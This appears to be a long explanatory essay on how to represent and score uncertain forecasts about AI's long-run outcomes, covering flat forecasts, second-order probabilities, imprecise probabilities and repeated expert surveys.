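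A flat forecast over five outcomes always scores 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8. A forecaster who puts 60% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others scores 0.2 if the favoured outcome happens and 1.2 if it doesn't. If the favoured outcome happens a fraction q of the time, the forecaster's average score is 1.2 − q, which is lower, and therefore better, than 0.8 when q is above 40%.

| Probability on the favoured outcome (the rest split evenly) | Score if right | Score if wrong | Beats a flat forecast if right more than |
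|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 30% of the time |
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.20 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 0.05 | 1.55 | 50% of the time |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 60% of the time |

The threshold is halfway between 20% and the probability that the forecaster states, so a somewhat overconfident forecaster can still beat a flat one. For example, someone who says 60% and is right 45% of the time averages 0.75. The threshold differs under other proper scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln p and p is the probability given to the outcome that happens, a forecaster who says 60% needs to be right about 39% of the time to match a flat one.

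A forecaster who puts 60% on one side of the fair die is right 20% of the time and has an average score of 1.0. The flat forecast averages 0.8, and nobody can expect to do better, so it is the best report for someone who knows everything about the die except how it will land.

A person who knows nothing also has a reason to write 20% five times. Any other forecast gives some outcome less than 20%, and scores worse than the flat forecast's 0.8 if that outcome happens. The flat forecast therefore has the best worst case, and Pettigrew's defence of the strong principle of indifference relies on this kind of reasoning. But this reasoning has the same weakness as the principle, because the forecast with the best worst case changes with the number of outcomes listed.

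Scoring many of an expert's forecasts can show whether they were informed, but scoring a single flat forecast can't. Someone who writes 20% for every outcome of every question always has an average score of 0.8. Someone who does this on half of the questions and makes calibrated 60% forecasts on the rest averages 0.7, because the 60% forecasts score 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.6. An expert with a good record on related questions has at least shown that they don't write 20% by default.

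### Signs of a considered flat view

Questions about the long-run effects of AI won't resolve for years, so survey designers need a way to tell now whether an even spread reflects knowledge. The simplest is to check whether the expert can give reasons for each outcome. An expert who has carefully considered a 20% chance of an extremely good future should be able to explain how it could happen and why the probability isn't 5% or 50%. Reasons are imperfect evidence, because intelligent people can invent them after choosing a number. They are more convincing if the expert wrote them down before giving the probabilities and included facts that would change the answer.

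Dividing the outcomes differently is a harder test to pass by accident. Suppose the survey splits "extremely bad" into extinction and all other extremely bad outcomes. An expert whose 20% was an estimate should divide it between the two new lines, perhaps as 8% and 12%. One who was spreading probability evenly will give each of the six lines about 17%, so the total for extremely bad outcomes rises to 33%. Consistency doesn't prove that an answer is well founded, though, since a careful person can be consistent about a guess.

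Conditional forecasts reveal still more, because a flat overall view can be made up of views that are not flat. Suppose an expert thinks that there is a 50% chance of an effective international agreement on AI safety, and gives these answers:

| | Best | Good | Neutral | Bad | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an agreement | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Without one | 5% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 35% |
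| Overall | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For this expert, the worst outcome is seven times as likely without an agreement, and knowing that is far more useful to a government than the flat overall answer. If the expert's numbers are calibrated, the forecast for whichever condition comes about also has a better expected Brier score, 0.75 against 0.8 for the flat one. An expert who knows nothing would probably give 20% for every outcome in both rows. So would someone who knew that the outcome was as random as a die roll, but few people believe that about AI.

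Some published results suggest that experts hold considered views. In the Delphi study, far fewer risks reached the 10% line with mitigations than without them, so the panel as a whole distinguished between the two scenarios. However, experts may lower their numbers simply because a question mentions mitigations. A survey could check for this by adding a scenario with a measure that sounds protective but specialists consider useless. If the probabilities fell just as far in that scenario, the experts would be responding to the wording.

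## Can a second layer of probability show how little is known?

A flat answer doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, but an expert could report that separately with a *second-order probability*, which is a probability assigned to the possible values of another probability. One expert might be almost certain that the right figure for an extremely bad outcome is close to 20%. Another might think it could be anything from 1% to 50%, with an average of 20%. Both would write 20% on an ordinary survey form.

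### Two flat views

Statisticians often describe a second layer over several outcomes with a *Dirichlet distribution*. It has one positive number for each outcome, a₁ to a_K, and the density it gives to a set of probabilities p₁ to p_K is proportional to

p₁^(a₁−1) × p₂^(a₂−1) × … × p_K^(a_K−1)

The numbers work like a count of past cases. If they add up to A, the person's credence in outcome k is a_k/A. Seeing outcome k once adds 1 to both a_k and A, so the credence becomes (a_k + 1)/(A + 1).

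| | Dirichlet(1,1,1,1,1) | Dirichlet(20,20,20,20,20) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in each outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Range with a 90% chance of containing an outcome's probability | 1% to 53% | 14% to 27% |
| Credence in outcome 1 after seeing it once | 33% | 21% |
| Credence in outcome 1 after seeing it ten times running | 73% | 27% |

The person in the right-hand column would need to see outcome 1 twenty times in a row to reach the 33% that the other person reaches after one case. *Resilience* is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence, and for a Dirichlet distribution it grows with A. It is related to Keynes's weight, but weight is the amount of evidence someone already has.

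Dirichlet(1,1,1,1,1) treats every possible set of five probabilities as equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference one level up, so the answers still depend on how the survey divides the outcomes. Someone who knows nothing also has no basis for choosing how large the five parameters should be. Statisticians have proposed 1/2 and 1/K as well as 1, where K is the number of outcomes. With five outcomes, seeing one of them occur once would raise its credence to 33% with parameters of 1, 43% with 1/2, and 60% with 1/5.

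There are no past cases of AI's long-run outcome to count, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether safety methods keep working on more capable systems or whether governments cooperate. The less such evidence would move an expert's 20%, the more resilient that credence is, and it may be resilient to one kind of evidence but not to another.

### Why the second layer drops out of a single choice

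Suppose a regulator must either permit or restrict a technology. Restricting it means a loss of 30 units whatever happens. Permitting it means a loss of 100 if there is a catastrophe and no loss otherwise. At a 20% credence in catastrophe, permitting has an expected loss of 20, which is lower than the loss from restricting.

A second layer doesn't change this. Let u(a, k) be the payoff of action a if outcome k happens, and let f be the second-order density over sets of probabilities p. The expected utility of the action is

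EU(a) = ∫ [p₁u(a,1) + … + p_K u(a,K)] f(p) dp

The payoffs are fixed, so they come out of the integral:

EU(a) = u(a,1) ∫ p₁ f(p) dp + … + u(a,K) ∫ p_K f(p) dp = m₁u(a,1) + … + m_K u(a,K)

Here m_k is the mean of p_k and is the person's ordinary credence in outcome k. The formula now depends only on these means. If the regulator thinks that the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, the expected cost of permitting is half of 0 plus half of 40, which is again 20. Anyone who maximises expected utility will therefore ignore the second layer in such a choice.

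The proof relies on *Miller's principle*, which links the two layers. If a person learned only that the probability of catastrophe was 40%, their credence in catastrophe should become 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* has a version for finitely many possible worlds, in which a probability is a weighted average of the probabilities that hold at those worlds.

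The result no longer holds when several events share one unknown probability. Suppose a regulator licenses two similar systems, each with a 20% chance of an accident. If the second layer is Dirichlet(20,20,20,20,20), the chance that both have an accident is 0.20 × 0.208, or 4.2%. If it is Dirichlet(1,1,1,1,1), the chance is 0.20 × 0.333, or 6.7%, because the first accident is then stronger evidence that the accident rate is high. A regulator who could cope with one accident but not two would need to know the second layer.

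### Learning and waiting

The second layer also matters if evidence can arrive before the decision. Suppose the regulator could wait two years for a sign of how dangerous the technology is, with a 25% chance that the sign is bad. Two advisers both put the probability of catastrophe at 20% today, but would revise that estimate differently after seeing the sign.

| | Fragile 20% | Resilient 20% |
|---|---|---|
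| Credence after a bad sign (25% chance) | 50% | 23% |
| Credence after a good sign (75% chance) | 10% | 19% |
| Expected cost of deciding now | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of deciding after the sign | 15 | 20 |

With the fragile credence, the regulator would restrict the technology after a bad sign, at a cost of 30, and permit it after a good one, at an expected cost of 10. The average is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15, compared with 20 for deciding now, so the evidence is worth 5 units. With the resilient credence, the regulator would permit the technology after either sign, so the evidence is worth nothing. If waiting costs 2 units, the regulator should wait in the first case, because the expected total is 17 rather than 20, and decide now in the second, because waiting would raise the total from 20 to 22.

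The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never raises the expected loss for someone who will use it rationally. But waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision, and a fragile credence doesn't guarantee that. If restriction carried a loss of 60 instead of 30, even a credence of 50% wouldn't justify it, and the sign would have no value with either adviser. Waiting also has no value if the evidence is likely to come only after the damage is done.

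### Is a probability of a probability meaningful?

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that a probability can itself have a probability. He held that probabilities are just people's degrees of belief, and that people can only have them about events that observation could settle. In his view, someone can assign a probability to "there will be a catastrophe by 2100" but not to "the probability of a catastrophe is between 10% and 20%", because there is no true probability to discover.

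De Finetti could still accept the Dirichlet calculations for repeated trials. He proved that if a person thinks the order of results in an endless series doesn't matter, their beliefs have the same form as a second layer of probability over the long-run frequencies. The second layer is then shorthand for what the person would expect after seeing various results. The fate of humanity isn't one of a series of trials, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

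The statistician Leonard Savage raised two other objections in 1954. The first is that averaging over the second layer produces an ordinary probability again, so the extra layer seems to achieve nothing. The second is that if doubts about the first layer justify adding a second, doubts about the second justify adding a third, and so on without end.

The regulator's choice about waiting answers the first objection, since two people with the same average can have good reason to act differently when they expect to learn. Good's answer to the regress was that each higher layer is vaguer than the one below, but errors in it usually matter less, so a person can stop when further thought isn't worth the effort. Suppose someone is unsure which Dirichlet distribution in the table to use and gives each a 50% chance. After one case of outcome 1, their credence in it is the average of 33.3% and 20.8%,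 or 27.1%. Giving Dirichlet(1,1,1,1,1) a 60% chance instead, a change of ten points in the third layer, would raise that credence by little more than one point, to 28.3%.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms replied to de Finetti that a degree of belief is a fact about a person. People can be unsure of such facts, even about themselves, and so can assign them probabilities. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) applied the requirement of coherence over time to these higher-order beliefs, and found the usual addition rule less problematic for probabilities of probabilities than for ordinary ones. Coherence over time requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences the person might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Both advisers meet this condition, since 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 and 0.25 × 23 + 0.75 × 19 both equal 20.

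Haim Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* treats the inner probability as the judgment of a better-informed source, which may be the same person later. It assumes that a justified probability expresses knowledge, so a less informed person can be uncertain about what that probability is.

For a one-off event such as the outcome of AI, Skyrms's and Gaifman's readings seem the most useful. An expert's second layer can be a forecast of their own credence in 2030, or of the credence that a better-informed panel will hold by then. A survey could later measure either credence.

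### Letting reliability affect the choice

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued that the quality of the evidence should affect even a single choice with no chance to learn. They imagined a woman invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and thinks they are equally good. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. Her credence that a given player will win is 50% in each match, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first and refuse the same odds on the others.

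In their procedure, the person first rates the reliability of every probability distribution compatible with what that person knows. The person then discards the distributions below a chosen level of reliability, works out the lowest expected utility of each action under the rest, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Reliability is not a probability here. If it were, the person could average over it, and it would drop out as in the proof above.

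The procedure can lead the regulator to different decisions in two cases with the same average estimate. If the sufficiently reliable estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from 18% to 22%, permitting the technology has an expected loss of at most 22, which is less than the loss of 30 from restricting it, so the regulator permits it. If they run from 5% to 40%, the expected loss could be as high as 40, so the regulator restricts it.

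The procedure's weakness is that its result depends on the cut-off for reliability. A stricter cut-off could shrink the second range to 15–25%, and the regulator would then permit the technology even though the evidence hadn't changed. This kind of caution can also increase losses. If 20% is a good estimate over many similar decisions, a regulator who always restricts will lose 30 each time to avoid an average loss of 20. The procedure is an early example of decision rules that avoid options with poorly known probabilities.

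### What a rating of confidence can mean

Surveys can get a second layer more simply by asking experts to rate their confidence in their own forecasts. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues did this in a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers about whether AI systems will have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel from a point of view of their own. Among researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The researchers' median confidence in their forecasts was 51%, close to the point on the scale labelled "somewhat confident".

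This 51% isn't a probability, because there is no event it could be the probability of. It can't be the chance that a forecast of 25% is correct, since one event can't prove such a forecast right or wrong. Multiplying the two numbers would also be meaningless. A respondent might use the rating to describe how much evidence they have, how resilient the forecast is, or only how comfortable they feel making forecasts.

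The word "confident" also changes meaning within the survey. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration, and the median among researchers was 65%. This is a credence about the system, which is a different quantity from the 51%, so comparing the two would not show whether researchers are "confident enough".

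The ratings may not measure knowledge. A sample of 825 American adults gave a median of 52%, almost the same as the researchers'. Technical expertise may be little help with a question about consciousness, or people with different amounts of evidence may use the scale in the same way. The researchers' ratings also had a standard deviation of 27 points, close to the 29 expected from numbers picked at random between 0 and 100, so their average doesn't describe a typical level of confidence.

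Ratings could still be useful for comparison. If the same person gives one forecast a rating of 80% and another a rating of 20%, the second is probably less resilient. Researchers could test this by asking for the forecasts again a year later and checking whether people who gave low ratings had revised their forecasts more.

### How far experts moved in nine months

The Forecasting Research Institute has put one of its long-run questions to LEAP, its expert panel, more than once. Panelists give the probability that AI's impact on society by the end of 2040 will reach each of six levels on a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The scale measures the size of the impact,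 not whether it is good or bad.

Murphy and colleagues report that in summer 2025 experts on average gave 63% to level 8 or above and 32% to level 9 or above. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the second survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its averages imply 70% and 35% for the same thresholds.

These averages could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first two surveys alone. If people who expected little from AI were more likely to drop out, the average would rise. A fairer test covers only people who answered both times, who included 264 experts or superforecasters. For each person, the institute calculated the mean expected level, which is an average of the levels weighted by that person's probabilities.

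| People who answered both times | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

So the experts who stayed did revise their views upwards, by a fifth of a level. The share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The published figures for the whole panel and for the repeat respondents use different measures, so it is unclear how much of the panel's rise came from changes in who answered. The comparison also can't show how the people who left would have revised their views.

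The average changed little, but some participants' answers changed more. Of those who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Many of the larger changes therefore cancelled out, so a panel's average can be much more resilient than its members' views.

Some of this movement may be noise. People asked the same question twice often give different answers even if they have learned nothing in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help distinguish noise from genuine updating. As a rough illustration, suppose all the large falls were noise and noise causes equally many large rises. Noise would then explain 11 of the 15 percentage points of large rises, leaving 4 for genuine revision. But some people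 surely had reasons to lower their estimates, so there was probably less noise than this.

Even genuine movement doesn't measure resilience by itself, because it also depends on how strong the new evidence was. Evidence about AI's abilities was arriving quickly. On 8 May 2026, three days before the second survey closed, the research group METR reported that a new model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Yet an expert could be surprised by such progress and still keep the same view of AI's impact, if they think slow adoption or energy shortages will limit that impact.

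Taking part may also have changed panelists' opinions. Between the two surveys, they answered questions on related topics, including whether AI will speed up its own development, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes. Experts outside the panel had less occasion to think about such questions, so their opinions may have changed less.

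Coherent forecasters can't expect to raise their estimates later, because if they did, they would raise them now. A single rise of 0.20 isn't a sign of incoherence, since nine months of evidence can be surprising in one direction. A long run of rises would suggest that the experts react too slowly to new evidence each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates in surveys about human-level AI, but those surveys asked different people.

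The impact question will never have an official answer, because the institute considers it inherently subjective. Nobody can score the forecasts for accuracy, but LEAP could score a second layer of probabilities by asking panelists how likely they are to stay within one level of their present answer, then asking the impact question again. If the average reply in 2025 had been 90%, the 74% who actually stayed within one level would have shown that panelists thought their views were more resilient than they were. Asking a random part of the panel again after only two weeks would help show how much of the movement was noise.

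## Should ignorance be stated as a range of probabilities?

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person with very little evidence shouldn't have an exact credence. On this view, an expert who has almost no idea how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe should answer "anywhere between 1% and 60%", even if the form asks for one number. An *imprecise probability* represents such a belief with a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single one.

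The best-known defenders of this view are the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley. They argue that evidence can fail to support any exact number, not just that people find it hard to put numbers on their beliefs. Levi distinguished someone who has thought clearly about the evidence and reached that conclusion from someone who has an exact credence but can't tell what it is. Elga (2010) rejects the view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* but gives a good example in its favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics or obvious symmetries for working out how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and a faster computer wouldn't help, so any exact answer seems arbitrary.

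### Lower and upper probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have exact credences. The lowest probability any member gives to an event is the event's *lower probability*, and the highest is its *upper probability*.

A range of probabilities and a single credence can both be understood in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays 100 units if there is a catastrophe, and an expert's probabilities for catastrophe run from 1% to 60%. The expert will buy the ticket for up to 1 unit and sell it for 60 or more, but will do neither at prices in between. An expert with a single credence of 20% will buy below 20 and sell above 20, and so is always willing to take at least one side of the bet.

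Being undecided is different from being indifferent. Offered a choice between the ticket and 20 units in cash, the expert with the exact credence is indifferent, but would take the cash if the offer rose to 21. The expert with the range is undecided at 20 units and still undecided at 21.

Someone with no basis for any figure therefore claims too much by writing "20%" next to each of five outcomes. That figure implies that catastrophe is exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of five, and that 21 units is a good price for the ticket. One way to measure the ignorance it leaves out is to add the lower probability of an event to the lower probability of its opposite, and subtract the total from 1. An exact 20% gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.80 = 0, as though the evidence had fully determined the probability. The range from 1% to 60% gives 1 − 0.01 − 0.40 = 0.59, and having no basis at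 all gives 1.

A credal set also avoids the cube factory paradox, where spreading probability evenly over length, area or volume gave three different answers. A set that contains every possible distribution over the cubes' edge lengths also contains every possible distribution over their volumes, so the answer is "0 to 100%" whichever quantity we use.

Ranges can also follow from exact judgments. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that AI systems will develop some dangerous ability and a 70% chance that safeguards against it will fail, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It can't be lower than 30% because the two figures add up to 130%, and the excess over 100% must be overlap. It can't be higher than 60% because both events can't be more likely than either one alone. Multiplying the figures gives 42%, which is correct only if the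 two events are independent.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the classic case for ranges in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of four bets pays $90 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | $30 |
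| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $60 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $30 to $90 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | $60 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. No single probability distribution can justify both choices for someone who maximises expected payoff. Preferring I to II makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, but preferring IV to III makes sense only if "blue or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", which means blue is more likely than red.

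The choices make sense if the unknown chances are treated as ranges. In both pairs, people choose the bet with a known chance, which also has the better worst case ($30 against $0 in the first pair, $60 against $30 in the second). This preference for known chances over unknown ones is called *ambiguity aversion*. The urn doesn't settle whether it is a good basis for policy, but it does show that people can treat two bets differently even when an even split over the unknown colours would give both the same probability.

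### Learning from a range

Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) describes a method for turning observations into ranges, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution starts with a number of imaginary past cases of each outcome. Walley fixed only their total, s, and allowed every possible way of dividing them among the outcomes. If an outcome has occurred n times in N real cases, the lowest probability comes from giving it none of the imaginary cases and the highest from giving it all of them:

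lower probability = n / (N + s)

upper probability = (n + s) / (N + s)

With s = 2, the results are as follows.

| Real cases | Times the outcome occurred | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 8% | 25% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.8% | 11.8% |

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model partly solves the problem of how to divide up the outcomes. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, repeats Walley's example of a bag of marbles of unknown colours, from which someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A Dirichlet distribution that adds one imaginary draw of each colour gives a 25% chance that the next marble is red if the listed colours are "red" and "not red", 22% if there are three colours, and 12.5% if there are ten. Walley's model gives a range of 12.5% to 37.5% however many colours are listed.

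The choice of s is still a judgment. With s = 1, the range for red shrinks to 14–29%. There are no past cases of advanced AI's long-run outcome to count, so the model would also give a range of 0 to 100% for every outcome on the survey. That range accurately reflects the lack of data, but it doesn't help a regulator.

Walley's model starts from complete ignorance about the next marble but still allows learning, because observations eventually outweigh every distribution in its set. Some other credal sets don't allow this. Suppose an expert's credence that current safety methods will keep working is "anything from 0 to 100%". The expert then sees three independent pieces of evidence, each nine times as likely if the methods will keep working as if they won't.

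| Starting credence | After one piece | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 42% |
| 1% | 8% | 88% |
| 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The committee members at 0% and 100% stay there whatever the evidence, and there are always others close enough to 0% to fill the gap, so the range remains 0 to 100%. This is called *belief inertia*, and Levi discussed it as early as 1980.

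Walley accepted that an empty starting point leads to an empty conclusion, and recommended starting with a range that is nearly complete. An expert who starts at 1–99% in this example ends at 88% or more after three pieces of evidence. The remedy works, but the result depends on the ends chosen for the range. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the final lower bound from 88% to 42%, and an expert with no evidence has no good reason to choose one over the other. Another proposal is to drop the committee members who gave the evidence an extremely low probability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has worked out the details.

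### Elga's pair of bets

Elga's objection is that people with ranges can turn down free money. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. They learn that they are about to receive two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with an exact credence will take at least one, because A is attractive when the chance of rain is below 60% and B when it is above 40%. For the person with the range, A's expected value is between −$5 and $12.50, and B's is between −$7.50 and $10. Many theories of imprecise probability would let them refuse A and then refuse B for the same reason, giving up a guaranteed $5.

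Elga considers betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. This prevents the mistake, but the evidence would then have to determine an exact price for every bet, and the range was used because the evidence is too poor to determine exact numbers.

The reply is that some rules for choosing with ranges do forbid refusing both bets, such as Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. A person who follows this rule and looks ahead can see that after accepting A they would also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst-case expected loss of $5. They can also see that after refusing A they would refuse B and get nothing, so they accept both. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014) is one of the papers that raised this kind of reply, and Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities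 should be sharp* (2012) corrected the original claim about Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a rule can be reasonable even if it permits refusing both bets. This is harder to accept, since the person knew about both offers in advance. But the case mainly shows the danger of making related decisions one at a time. A government that considers two safety measures together, for example, can see what the pair would achieve.

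### White's coin

Roger White objects that learning something apparently irrelevant can undermine a good credence. Suppose a person knows nothing about a claim, but White knows whether it is true. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints the coin so that the person can't tell which side is heads. He then tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up.

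Before seeing the result, the person's credence in heads was exactly 50%. The person now knows that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so their credence in heads must match their credence in the claim, which is 0 to 100%. Their credence in heads would also have widened to 0 to 100% if the other side had landed face up. This widening is called *dilation*.

This seems to break the rule that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. The person's credence in heads is 50% now, even though they know it will become the range 0 to 100% whichever side lands up. Topey concludes in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of Joyce's account must either reject this rule or admit that the credences in White's case should be exact.

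Looking at individual members of the committee removes some of the mystery.

| Credence in the claim | Credence in heads before | After the affirming side lands up | After the denying side lands up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Every member obeys the rule, since the last two figures in each row average 50%. The toss is irrelevant only to a member whose credence in the claim is exactly 50%. The two final ranges are the same, but the sets behind them differ because the members have swapped places. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, and it also shows that a credal set contains more than a range for each event.

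Dilation still has a drawback. Suppose someone offers the person a bet on heads that wins $12 or loses $10. Before the person sees the coin, the bet's expected value is $1. Afterwards, the expected value ranges from −$10 to $12, and an ambiguity-averse person would refuse the bet. That person would have a reason not to look at the coin, so Good's result about free evidence doesn't fully carry over from exact credences to ranges. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which credal sets are reasonable, could prevent this.

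The width of the range an expert gives in a survey doesn't measure how much evidence the expert has. The range can widen when the expert learns something. It can also be wide when evidence is plentiful but conflicting, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree.

### Scoring a range

In 2012, the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no proper scoring rule exists for ranges of probabilities if the score is an ordinary number that changes smoothly with the forecast. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler published a neater proof in 2016, and Schoenfield published a simple version in 2017.

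For example, suppose a forecast of p for a yes-or-no event receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. To score a range, we might average the penalties at its two ends. A forecast of 10–50% then receives a penalty of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. A plain 30% receives 0.49 and 0.09, which is lower in both cases, so nobody trying to get a good score would report the range. If we instead count only the better end, a forecast of 0–100% gets a perfect score every time, so everyone would give it.

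Any other rule based on the same penalties has one of three problems. If the range's two penalties are too high, some exact forecast does at least as well whatever happens. If they are too low, the range beats some exact forecast whatever happens, so a person who sincerely holds that exact credence has a reason to report the range instead. If they are between these extremes, the range gets exactly the same penalties as some single number, so a forecaster gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

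Philosophers have looked for ways around the result. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe a standard weaker than strict propriety that a score for ranges can meet. Levinstein suggests that the problem affects people whose belief is definitely a range, but not people whose exact credence is indeterminate.

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, use choices between bets instead of a score. The traditional version of this method finds the urn for which a person would just as soon bet on a red ball as on the event. If the person is indifferent when 22% of the balls are red, 22% is the *matching probability*. For people with ranges, this number mixes belief with attitude to ambiguity. In a common model, it is

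matching probability = α × lower + (1 − α) × upper

where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. Someone with a range of 10–50% and an α of 0.7 has a matching probability of 0.07 + 0.15 = 22%. So does someone with a range of 20–40% and an α of 0.9. Asking about the opposite event doesn't separate them, because both would answer 62%.

Abdellaoui and colleagues solve this by using urns whose contents are only partly known. Suppose at least 10% of the balls are red, at least 50% are blue, and the rest could be either. The chance of drawing red is then between 10% and 50%. If a person is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue, their range for the event must be 10–50%. Their α cancels out of each comparison, provided that they have the same attitude to ambiguity about the urn as about the event.

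In three experiments with real incentives, covering chips drawn from a bag and natural quantities such as temperature, most participants had ranges of probabilities rather than exact ones. The ranges were narrower when people had more information, and they usually agreed with objective probabilities where these existed. In the chip experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked participants to state a range directly. Stated ranges were generally similar to those inferred from choices, but tended to be wider when people had a lot of information.

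This is the best answer so far to the incentive problem, at least for events that will be settled soon. Nobody can pay out on a forecast of human extinction, but that is true of exact forecasts as well as ranges, so it isn't a reason to prefer exact forecasts.

### How a precise Bayesian explains the same cases

Someone who thinks credences should always be exact can still tell knowledge from ignorance by how resilient a credence is. But resilience doesn't explain the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, because the second layer of probability makes no difference to a single choice. A precise Bayesian who sees no difference between blue and yellow gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and is indifferent between the bets in each pair. On this view, the usual choices are a mistake, and a further calculation supports this. Holding bets I and IV together pays exactly $90 whichever colour comes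 up, and so does holding II and III. Someone who pays $1 to swap II for I, and another $1 to swap III for IV, has spent $2 for the same guaranteed $90. Defenders of ranges can reply, as they do to Elga, that a sensible person would compare the two packages as a whole.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often has an advantage. A suspicious person might expect few blue marbles when offered a bet on blue, and many when offered a bet against it. The probabilities are exact in both cases but depend on the offer. Some experiments also suggest that Ellsberg's pattern is less common than people usually assume.

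A precise Bayesian can add that ranges have exact limits too, and that if the evidence about AI is too poor to support 20% rather than 21%, it is also too poor to support a lower limit of 1% rather than 1.3%. The usual practical defence is that every model of belief simplifies, and a range is detailed enough for many problems where a single number isn't.

A survey can collect ranges while the philosophical dispute remains open, because on either side's reading a range gives information that a single figure such as "20%" does not. Elga claims only that a rational person has *some* exact credence, and his position allows that the same evidence might permit several. A precise Bayesian can therefore read "1% to 60%" as the credences the expert thinks a reasonable person could hold. Levi or Joyce would read it as the expert's actual belief.

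### What people do when a survey accepts ranges

Many people give a range if a survey lets them. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of people over 50 (*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, 2019). Respondents without dementia gave the percentage chance that they would develop it. The interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or rounded, and those who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range.

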